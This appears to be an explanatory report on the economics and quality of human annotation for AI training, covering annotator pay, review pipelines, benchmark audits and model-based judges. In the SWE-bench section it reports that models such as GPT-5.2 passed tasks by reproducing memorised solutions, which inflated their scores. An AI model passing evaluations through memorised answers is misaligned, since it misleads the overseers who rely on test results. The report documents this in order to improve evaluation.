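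Highly qualified annotators can face similar pressure. The Turkish news site bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, who had worked on a project for a leading AI company in 2026. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changes to the guidelines, and some posted "No DMs!" on their profiles.

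This is one anonymous account of a project that may not have been typical, but it shows how a company can pay for expertise and then prevent people from using it. If an expert needs 30 minutes to check an answer and gets 10, the company saves two-thirds of the wages for that task but may get a judgement that a less qualified person could have made.

Wages are even lower in some other countries. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan woman who had worked nights on Meta's AI products for Sama, an outsourcing firm. She earned about $230 a month before tax, or $1.33 an hour if she worked five eight-hour shifts a week. Meta's software tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks, among other things.

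A company could raise that wage tenfold and still pay less than the American median. But if it pays the vendor more, the extra money may not reach the workers. Arends cites a finding that five large technology companies together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. To raise annotators' pay, a company would have to specify the wage in the contract and check that the vendor paid it.

Time pressure also tempts annotators to let a chatbot do the work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model on a text summarisation task. They based the estimate on workers' keystrokes and on software that recognises machine-written text. Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference labels because annotators click on an answer and leave no text to analyse.

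An annotator who copies a chatbot's choices could pass many of the usual checks, since a capable model is fairly consistent and gets most easy questions right. The company would then be unknowingly paying human wages for AI feedback, and labels from annotators who used the same model would share its biases. Better pay might reduce the temptation to copy by making careful work worth the time, but a bonus for accuracy could increase it if annotators think the chatbot is more likely to be right than they are.

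### What expertise adds

When annotators can't judge an answer however hard they try, the company needs different people. But the evidence that experts produce better labels is hard to interpret, because experts in these studies usually also take more time. When Hosking and colleagues rechecked their crowd workers' verdicts, they found many more errors in the authoritative-sounding answers than the workers had, but some of that gap may come from taking more care rather than from expertise.

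Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The gap therefore reflects both annotator skill and the difficulty of the pairs. Removing the weaker annotators' labels did not make the reward model more accurate, because it also removed some useful information. Hiring better annotators can therefore help a company even when discarding its current annotators' labels does not.

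Extra time can increase agreement even among equally skilled people. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest when they hadn't discussed their choices, and on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can correct an oversight or reveal that two people read the instructions differently. But one person may also give in to the other, so the labels weren't necessarily more accurate.

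Finding experts is also a problem. Mercor, a vendor that supplies professionals to AI companies, claims to accept only 1 to 2% of applicants, according to bianet. An AI avatar interviews applicants by video and analyses their speech patterns and the technical depth of their answers. The low acceptance rate shows that many people want the work, but the interview may not pick those who judge chatbot answers well. People with PhDs complain that they see no pattern in who gets hired.

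Even well-chosen experts disagree about some things, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did. Expertise is most valuable for questions that a field has an accepted way to settle, such as whether two medicines interact dangerously.

### The price of a million expert labels

A rough budget shows whether a large AI company could afford experts. The times and wages in this table are assumptions.

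| Plan for one million comparisons | Hours of work | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| One general annotator per pair, 5 minutes at $20 an hour | 83,000 | $1.7 million |
| One expert per pair, 30 minutes at $100 an hour | 500,000 | $50 million |
| Three experts per pair, 30 minutes each at $100 an hour | 1.5 million | $150 million |
| One expert for a tenth of the pairs, one general annotator for the rest | 125,000 | $6.5 million |

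The five minutes are consistent with the estimate for OpenAI's summaries, and $20 an hour is somewhat above the American median of $15. The expert wage is harder to check. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each per day, which could be 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour or four hours' at $33. The average wage could be well below $100 an hour, though a specialist doctor might ask for much more. At $200 an hour, the most expensive plan would cost $300 million in wages.

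Customers also pay the vendor's share. Mercor had annualised gross revenue of about $2 billion in June 2026, according to bianet, and the $4 million a day it paid contractors comes to roughly $1.5 billion a year. Customers therefore seem to pay about $1.40 for each dollar that reaches a contractor, although the two figures are from different months and Mercor was growing fast. At that rate, three experts per pair would cost about $205 million.

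The largest AI companies can clearly afford the most expensive plan in the table. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the plan would take about 1% of revenue, and its cost is only about a tenth of what customers were already paying Mercor each year. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, it would take about 20%, which few managers would approve for a single dataset.

Companies may not need three expert opinions on every pair of responses they use for training. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected only one label per pair of summaries so that they could cover more pairs. Three opinions make more sense for a smaller set of test questions, where one wrong label could mislead the company about its model.

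The mixed plan costs much less, but the company has to know which pairs need an expert. It can easily route a question about a drug interaction to a pharmacist. But if an answer about travel plans contains a subtle medical error, a general annotator may not realise that there is anything to check.

### Specialists, time and supervision

Finding enough expert hours is harder than finding the money. The labels would take 1.5 million hours, which is 750 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. A company would need 25,000 experts working ten hours a week to get them within six weeks, the length of the small contract Lambert described. That is most of Mercor's 30,000 contractors, who come from many different professions.

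Narrow fields are even harder to staff. Suppose 20,000 of the million comparisons each need opinions from three children's heart specialists. At 30 minutes per opinion and $100 an hour, this takes 30,000 hours and costs $3 million. If 100 specialists each work five hours a week, they will need 60 weeks. Finishing in six weeks would take 1,000 specialists.

Doubling or tripling the pay would persuade more doctors to take part, but most of them have patients to see, and training new ones takes years. Labels also go out of date, as Meta's did within a month. If the specialists take more than a year, many of their labels will describe answers from models the company has already replaced. Test questions and reference answers from specialists could stay useful for longer than preference labels, because facts about children's hearts change more slowly than a model's writing style.

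Supervision is also scarce. Stiennon and colleagues thank 36 contractors by name. Spending an hour a week with each of them would be close to a full-time job for one researcher. Giving 25,000 experts the same attention would take 625 researchers working full time. A company can hire team leaders instead, but they first have to learn what the researchers want, and they need time to answer questions.

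Wages are the easiest part of the problem for a very rich company to solve. It is harder to find enough specialists who can work within the company's training schedule, and enough people who understand the goal to explain it to those specialists. A smaller company has both of these problems and may also run out of money.

### Users as annotators

AI companies also collect judgements from the people who use their products. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Users are numerous and know what they wanted from their questions. But nobody pays them to be careful, and because they write the prompts, a company can't easily repeat items or insert questions with known answers.

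Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful ones. The company takes the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model more often than not, while someone who clicks at random should pick each model half the time. In their model, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

$$P(\text{picks stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

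Here μ is how often fully attentive users prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 74%, a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks the stronger model about 55% of the time. The company can estimate η from each user's record of choices without reading the questions or answers.

How well this works depends on the gap between the two models. The next table, calculated the same way as for expert audits, shows how many choices the company needs from each user to have an 80% chance of accepting a fully attentive user and a 5% chance of accepting a user with an attentiveness of 0.2.

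| Attentive users prefer the stronger model | Users with attentiveness 0.2 pick it | Choices needed per user |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | 60% | about 6 |
| 74% of the time | 55% | about 40 |
| 55% of the time | 51% | about 960 |

The first two rows match pairs of models that Cai and Li tested. The last row might describe two recent versions of the same model, whose answers are the ones a company most needs labeled. Few users would make 960 such choices. Widening the gap makes inattentive users easier to spot, but Cai and Li cite earlier work in which very unequal pairs were poor training data.

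The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users, each with 50 comparisons. A reward model made the users' attentive choices, and coin flips decided the rest. The researchers then used DPO to train a chat model on the labels of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Compared with training on everyone's labels, this raised the model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points in the main tests. Filtering did not help when the same model wrote both answers. Knowing each user's true attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

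Real users would be harder to sort than the simulated ones, who made only random mistakes and otherwise agreed with the reward model. A real user might read every answer carefully and prefer the weaker model because its answers are brief. Cai and Li acknowledge that choices alone can't distinguish inattention from different tastes. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with mixed tastes, or may strongly prefer that model but pay attention only a fifth of the time. The main version of their method assumes that all attentive users prefer the stronger model at the same rate, so it would treat the attentive person with mixed tastes as careless.

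If the method worked on real people, 20,000 users making 50 choices each would supply a million comparisons without being paid. Their choices may be better evidence than an annotator's about tone, length and usefulness. They are less reliable for factual accuracy, because people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together can tell whether the reply was clear, but usually not whether it was right.

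## What layers of review catch and what they miss

Companies and their vendors rarely have to trust a single annotator. In a quality assurance pipeline, other people can test the annotator, check the label and recheck a sample of the batch before the label is used in training. Adding layers of review removes more of the mistakes a second person would notice, but does little about mistakes the second person would also make.

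### From screening to acceptance

Pipelines vary, but a thorough one has seven steps:

1. Screening: the vendor checks applicants' identity and qualifications and gives them a test.
2. Training: new annotators study the guideline and practise on items for which someone explains the right label.
3. First label: an annotator judges the item.
4. Second review: another annotator approves the label, changes it or sends it back.
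5. Audit: a senior reviewer rechecks a sample of the approved labels.
6. Rework: annotators redo the labels that failed, or the whole batch if the sample contained too many errors.
7. Acceptance: the buyer checks a sample of the delivered batch and accepts it or returns it.

A second reviewer who sees every label can correct every mistake they notice. An audit checks only a sample, so it mainly measures quality. If the vendor rechecks one label in twenty, the other nineteen stay as they were unless the result is bad enough to trigger rework. When careful people often disagree about the right label, the sample has to be large to measure quality reliably. The buyer's own check comes last, when the training schedule may leave no time to repeat the work.

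### What each reviewer adds

Suppose 10% of labels are defective, and each of two reviewers independently corrects 70% of the defects that reach them. The first reviewer leaves 3% of labels defective, and the second leaves 0.9%.

Now suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points are faults that every reviewer misses. The two reviewers cut the other 6 points to about 0.5, but the 4 points remain, so about 4.5% of labels are still defective. In general, if *d* is the initial defect rate, *s* the share of defects that everyone misses, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches one of the others, and *k* the number of reviewers,

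$$\text{remaining defect rate} = d\,\left[s + (1-s)(1-c)^k\right]$$

| Reviewers | Defective labels if reviewers can catch every kind of fault | Defective labels if everyone misses 4 of the 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 4.2% |

In the last column, the third reviewer costs as much as the second but removes less than half a point.

A company can't easily find out which column describes its own data. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same 1,000 labels, of which 100 are defective. If each finds 70 defects, and their misses are independent, about 49 will be on both lists. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations, and their formula gives the right total here: 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. But if every reviewer misses the same 40 defects, and each finds 70% of the other 60, each list has about 42 defects, with about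 29 on both, and the formula gives about 60. The reviewers have found about 55 defects between them and would conclude that about 5 are left, when there are about 45.

Reviewers can miss several of the defects described earlier. A reviewer who checks labels against a bad guideline will approve the labels that follow it. A reviewer who lives in the United States may not notice that an American hotline number is a problem for users elsewhere, and a confident false statement can fool the reviewer as easily as the annotator.

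Reviewers also reverse some good labels. In the simpler case, if each of the two reviewers wrongly reverses just 1% of the good labels, 2.1% of labels end up defective instead of 0.9%. Reviewers who share a bias could do more damage, because they would tend to reverse the labels of annotators who don't share it.

The 70% catch rate also depends on who does the reviewing and how much time they take. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, a writer who trains language models, describes a friend's work for Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI. The friend wrote maths questions with a single correct answer, then corrected a model's reasoning line by line until it reached that answer. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every question. Half of his tasks were reviews of their questions, and reviewing paid $25 an hour instead of the advertised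 $50.

In one second-hand account, reviewing paid less than writing. That gives skilled people a reason to prefer writing, even though finding the flaw in someone else's question can be the harder job. The account doesn't show whether the lower rate made reviews worse or how common such pay gaps are.

### A coding test that OpenAI repaired

Published figures on faults that survive review are easier to find for AI benchmarks than for preference labels. One of the best documented cases is SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 that measures whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task gives the model the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects and a description of a problem to fix. The model succeeds if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests, including some that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

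Some of those hidden tests were unfair. In one task, a user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, the model's code had to display a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the model never saw.

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could work on their own, which is part of how it assesses their risks, so it had a reason to fix a test that underestimated them. It also had a standard for judging the tasks, since a task is unfair if a valid solution fails.

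OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company repaired SWE-bench. Its engineers carefully labelled 50 tasks to create an entrance test, which all 93 participating software developers had to pass. The developers also received detailed feedback during training. OpenAI gave each of 1,699 tasks to three developers, who separately rated, from 0 to 3, how unclear the description was and how likely the hidden tests were to reject valid solutions. It discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or flagged another major problem.

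OpenAI discarded a task if any one developer objected to it, which favours removal. Suppose three developers review each task independently, and each catches 70% of flawed tasks and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. This rule would catch 97% of the flawed tasks but also lose 27% of the sound ones. A majority vote would catch 78% of the flawed tasks and lose 3% of the sound ones. OpenAI could use the stricter rule because it needed only 500 tasks, and it filtered out 68.3% of those it had examined.

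The repair helped. OpenAI's GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original test. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The cost was probably modest for a company of OpenAI's size. If each of the 5,097 reviews took an hour at $100, the total would be about $510,000.

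### What the developers missed

By early 2026, the best models solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

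In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others that the project's developers had fixed at the same time. The remaining 7 had other problems.

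The 59.4% applies only to the problems chosen for review because a model often failed them. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so this selection favored problems with flawed tests. The engineers found 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the full set of 500.

The true number may be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. Tests that reject correct solutions are probably rarer among them, since o3 solved those problems reliably. But a model can pass a flawed test because the test is too lenient or because the model has memorized the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes.

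Even 16% is more than three good, independent reviewers should have left. If each had caught 70% of the flawed tasks, only 2.7% would have escaped all three. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks it examined, so at most about 70% could have been flawed. Those that escaped would then make up at most 1.9% of all tasks examined, or about 6% of those that survived. Either the developers each caught less than 70% of the flawed tasks, or they tended to miss the same ones. The engineers in 2026 may also have applied a stricter standard.

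Overly strict tests are hard to spot by reading, because the reviewer has to imagine correct solutions that differ from the official one. The developers in 2024 also weren't necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, although they had time to study them. By 2026, OpenAI had dozens of attempts by a strong model at each problem, which showed where to look. Extra reviewers could not have provided that information in 2024.

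SWE-bench Verified had another fault that reviewing the tasks could not prevent. The software projects are public, so the solutions can end up in models' training data. OpenAI warned in 2024 that this was likely. In the 2026 audit, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

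### Faults in two other tests

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five trained software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

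The engineers had to form their own opinion before using the automated analysis. This is a sensible precaution in any second review, because a person who has already seen a verdict may just accept it. But both reviews covered only the tasks the filter picked out, so the estimate leaves out any faults among the other 445 tasks.

The two reviews differed most on tests lenient enough to let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. These faults are easy to overlook because they raise a model's score, and nobody has a reason to investigate a success.

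FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, had even more known errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems for the research organisation Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised a thorough human review before it published corrections. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the 12 June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

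| Test | Items | Items with known faults | Share of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82, among the 138 audited | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 200 to 249 | About 30% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

The audits used different methods, so the table doesn't rank the tests by quality. FrontierMath is still the most surprising case, because a problem with one right answer gives reviewers about as firm a standard as possible. But a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the only way to check the official answer may be to solve the problem again. If two mathematicians each spent eight hours on every problem, their wages at $100 an hour would total $560,000. A large AI company could easily pay that, but it would also need to find specialists in the right branches of mathematics.

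### What test items can show about preference labels

These cases show that expert review can leave many faults even when reviewers have a standard and the organisation has money and a reason to act. They don't show how many preference labels are defective. Checking a software task requires understanding a project's code and imagining solutions nobody has written, while comparing two short recipes takes a few minutes. An audit of test items may therefore find a much higher defect rate than an audit of simple comparisons, or a lower one if the answers being compared contain confidently stated errors.

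The main difference is how people find the faults. The SWE-bench audits started from models' attempts at the tasks, and engineers could then show that a test was rejecting working code. Preference training gives no comparable sign that something is wrong. If annotators favour long answers, the reward model scores long answers higher, and a chat model that writes them gets high scores. Training appears to be going well until someone measures the result in another way, as Meta did when it tested its emoji-heavy model on live users.

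Even after review, a company may be unable to prove that a particular label is wrong. An engineer can show that a hidden test for a coding task is faulty by writing a valid solution that fails it, but no one can prove in the same way that a preference between two poems is wrong.

### Scale AI's work for Google

When a vendor runs the annotation pipeline, the customer depends on checks it may never see. Scale AI's work for Google is a disputed example. Google was Scale's largest client and accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million in revenue in 2024, according to a Reuters report relayed by Verdict.

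In 2025, Inc. magazine reported on "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, a Futurism article. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described large amounts of spam from contractors, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

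Former workers told Inc. that some projects required particular degrees but nobody checked whether contractors had them, and that reviewers could not keep up. One former manager of a review queue said Scale had once sent their team 800 spammers. Many spammers reportedly got paid anyway, and some who lost their accounts came back by disguising their location. Scale's countermeasures included barring contractors from certain countries and telling supervisors to use software that tries to detect ChatGPT's writing.

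Scale rejected the story as full of inaccuracies. It said the documents showed clear safeguards for detecting and removing spam before anything reached customers.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents and interviews describe spam inside Scale's pipeline, while Scale's defence is about the data it delivered. Landymore gives no figure for how much spam reached Google, if any did. Settling the matter would require comparing the delivered data with Scale's records of who produced it. Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025, so it was evidently still willing to buy, but we can't tell from that what it knew about the spam.

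### What Meta's investment shows

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. It was already one of Scale's largest customers, and Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* reported that it had agreed to spend much more with the company. Meta had therefore seen far more of Scale's data than most outsiders had, so its investment might suggest that the labels weren't poor.

But Meta was also buying leadership, because the deal brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI unit when many observers thought Meta was falling behind. The price is therefore weak evidence of the quality of Scale's labels.

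Perrigo (2025), in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, reports that OpenAI and Google began winding down their work with Scale after Meta's investment. Rival vendors told him that AI companies don't want competitors to learn what data they use, so the departures don't show that Scale's labels were bad.

Rivals also criticized Scale's quality directly. A summary of Business Insider's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO* gives Mercor's average pay as $95 an hour, compared with roughly $30 at Scale and another vendor, Surge. Scale replied that its data quality metrics were at record highs. Mercor has an interest in criticizing Scale because the two compete for customers. Scale's reply is also hard to assess without knowing what the metrics measure. If they measure agreement between annotators, for example, they could reach record highs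 because the annotators had come to share a bias.

### What outsourcing hides from the buyer

A buyer may not know who made its labels. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including an advertisement that showed an Outlier account. If one person passes the entrance test and sells the account to another, the vendor's records will still list a qualified annotator. The buyer can test the labels, but its checks on the original applicant don't cover the person now doing the work.

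A former Mercor employee told Gazetteer SF that a young manager had run a project for Anthropic that required PhD-level computer science expertise, and that his father had done most of the work. Forbes had earlier reported that the manager sent his father and brother hundreds of thousands of dollars in so-called bonus payments. The former employee also said that the manager often paid the project's contractors through a payment app and recorded the money as special bonuses. Mercor says its founders didn't know about this practice.

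The father may have been well qualified, and the allegation doesn't show that his work was bad. But a customer who pays for a group of experts expects several independent judgements. If one person does most of the work, their habits and blind spots appear throughout the dataset, and reviewers who check each item separately might find nothing wrong.

Secrecy also keeps information from getting back to the buyer. Outlier doesn't reveal its clients, according to AlgorithmWatch. circe's friend worked on projects with code names such as "Cabbage Patch", and the platform forbade workers from talking to one another there. An annotator who notices a contradiction in the guideline has to hope that the vendor will tell the buyer. In OpenAI's summary project, by contrast, annotators could ask the researchers directly.

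The friend eventually lost his account for an alleged violation that Outlier wouldn't specify, so he couldn't learn from any mistake he might have made. If Outlier was wrong, the buyer had no obvious way to find out that it had lost a capable mathematician.

Confidential instructions aren't always well controlled, either. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports on a Business Insider investigation that found 85 Scale documents open to anyone with the link, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Outsiders could edit some of the files, so someone could have changed a document without the client's knowledge.

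Each of the leading AI companies spends around $1 billion a year on human data, according to an estimate a rival vendor's chief executive gave Perrigo. A buyer that large can demand more from a vendor, such as a record of who made each label, how long it took, who reviewed it and whether anyone changed it. It can also slip its own known-answer questions into the work and interview annotators without the vendor present.

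The buyer can also send the same thousand pairs of answers to two vendors and compare the labels. If one vendor has a spam problem, its labels will look much more random than the other's. But if annotators at both vendors favour confident answers, the two batches will match and the comparison won't reveal the bias.

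## Whether models can check or replace human annotators

AI companies can also pay for models that check or produce labels. A model costs a fraction of a cent per judgement, can run at any hour, and often has more medical or programming knowledge than the annotator it replaces. If it judged answers as well as a careful expert, companies would need few human labels, and most of the problems described so far would shrink.

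### Pointing out what a reviewer missed

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to find faults in an answer and describe them to the person reviewing it (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the edited code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it.

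OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and trained the critic to earn high scores from it. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

The critic was compared with human reviewers from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The critic still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and often didn't know the software library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

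The critic also raised far more false alarms than people did, both trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. A company can make the critic comment less, but the critic then misses more real bugs. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

They also ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, another person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

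The 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, so it doesn't show how many "flawless" answers were faulty overall. Some reviewers may also have believed a false critique. Still, reviewers seem to find about four times as many problems per hour when they check flagged answers with the critic's critiques to guide them.

A critic is most valuable for faults that people tend to miss. In the earlier example with faults that every reviewer missed, three reviewers left 4.2% of labels defective. A single reviewer would leave 3.8% defective if a critic helped them catch half of those faults. But people still notice some things that models miss, as the engineers did with SWE-bench Pro's overly lenient tests.

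McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models could also introduce new consistent biases. If a critic always flags brief answers as a problem, reviewers may start to mark them down. The study did not test whether labels made with a critic's help lead to a better chat model.

### Labels from a model

A company can also let a model judge answers alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the two basic formats. The model can compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie, or it can score a single answer. These judgments, known as AI feedback, can replace preference labels. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reward modelling and filtering training data among their established uses.

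Model judgements are much cheaper than human ones. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports costs of $100 for about 50,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5 and $720 for 2,000 by people on Mechanical Turk, so each human comparison cost 180 times as much. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Han and Kim collected 129,770 judgements from five recent models for $236.69. At that price, a million judgements would cost about $1,800, compared with $1.7 million in wages for general annotators in the earlier budget.

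Han and Kim's judgements also arrived in just under 24 hours. A company with a fast, cheap judge can label answers from the newest version of its model before they become outdated. It can also relabel everything after fixing a mistake in the guideline, although someone still has to notice the mistake and decide what the guideline should say.

Even older models agreed with annotators about as often as annotators agreed with one another. In the Mechanical Turk study, GPT-3.5 matched human labels 66.5% of the time, and people matched one another 67.5%. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators on 59.7% of comparisons and with the majority of three on 68.6%. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time, because ties were allowed.

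So a model can replace an ordinary crowd worker at a tiny fraction of the cost. These figures don't show that the model's labels are correct, since it may share the crowd worker's biases.

Models tend to be more consistent than human annotators, but not always. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5, with its random variation switched off, gave almost the same scores each time. GPT-6 Luna was much less stable when scoring news summaries. An earlier experiment, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), found that ratings and direct choices could contradict each other in about 60% of the feedback, whether it came from GPT-3.5 or from people.

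Model judges also make systematic errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and to the order of the answers. A company can counter the order effect by running every comparison in both orders, as the Mechanical Turk team did. A preference for confident answers is harder to remove. Human annotators share it to different degrees, but one model may apply it in the same way to a million pairs, and collecting more votes from that model won't cancel it.

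### Sending the hard pairs to people

If models handle easy pairs well, a company can save its annotators for the rest. For *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, developed a way to find the pairs that need a person:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task, some principles and a few examples.
2. Engineers train a reward model on these labels. They then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice.
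3. They keep the labels with strong support and reverse the ones that the scores strongly contradict. People label the doubtful pairs in the region where GPT-4o is most often wrong.
4. Engineers train a new reward model on the reliable labels and the human ones, counting each human label several times, and repeat the process.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, and on summaries of Reddit posts. With human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, accuracy in predicting human preferences rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. On HH-RLHF, choosing pairs with the method improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as having humans label the same number of random pairs. Without human labels, five rounds of retraining produced almost no improvement.

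The next table shows how often chat models trained on the resulting labels beat their starting version, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Source of the training labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on 6–7% of pairs chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
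| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On HH-RLHF, labels from GPT-4o alone did not improve the model. The routed labels worked slightly better than having humans label every pair. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because their method leaves out some noisy human labels.

Routing could make experts affordable for smaller companies. One expert opinion on each of a million pairs would cost $50 million in the earlier budget, but opinions on 6% of them would cost $3 million. Routing also helps identify which pairs need an expert, as long as the reward model is uncertain about the pairs that the model labels incorrectly.

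If GPT-4o regularly prefers confident wrong answers, the reward model will learn to prefer them too. Its scores will then strongly support those labels, so they won't look doubtful or be flagged for human review. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the strongly supported labels as a safeguard, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a set of 100,000. If 5% of the sampled labels were wrong, the check would find at most about five mistakes, probably too few to show what they had in common.

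### When reward models reject the human label

Models can also check existing human labels for mistakes. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked HH-RLHF with eight reward models that had scored well on a public leaderboard. For each pair of answers, they counted how many models gave the higher score to the one the annotator had chosen.

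| Reward models that agreed with the annotator | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| One to three | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All eight | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows make up more than 25% of the dataset, which the paper describes as a sign of serious quality problems. But reward models learn from labels made by people or other models, so the committee could be wrong instead.

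To find out, three people rejudged 40 pairs from each of the four groups and explained their choices. Unlike the original annotators, they could say that both answers were good or both were bad. When all eight models had rejected a label, these people usually rejected it too. In one such pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator had preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

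Among the pairs that no model supported and where the new majority overruled the annotator, the researchers attributed 64% to clear mistakes. If this small sample is representative, such mistakes make up at most about 4.6% of the dataset.

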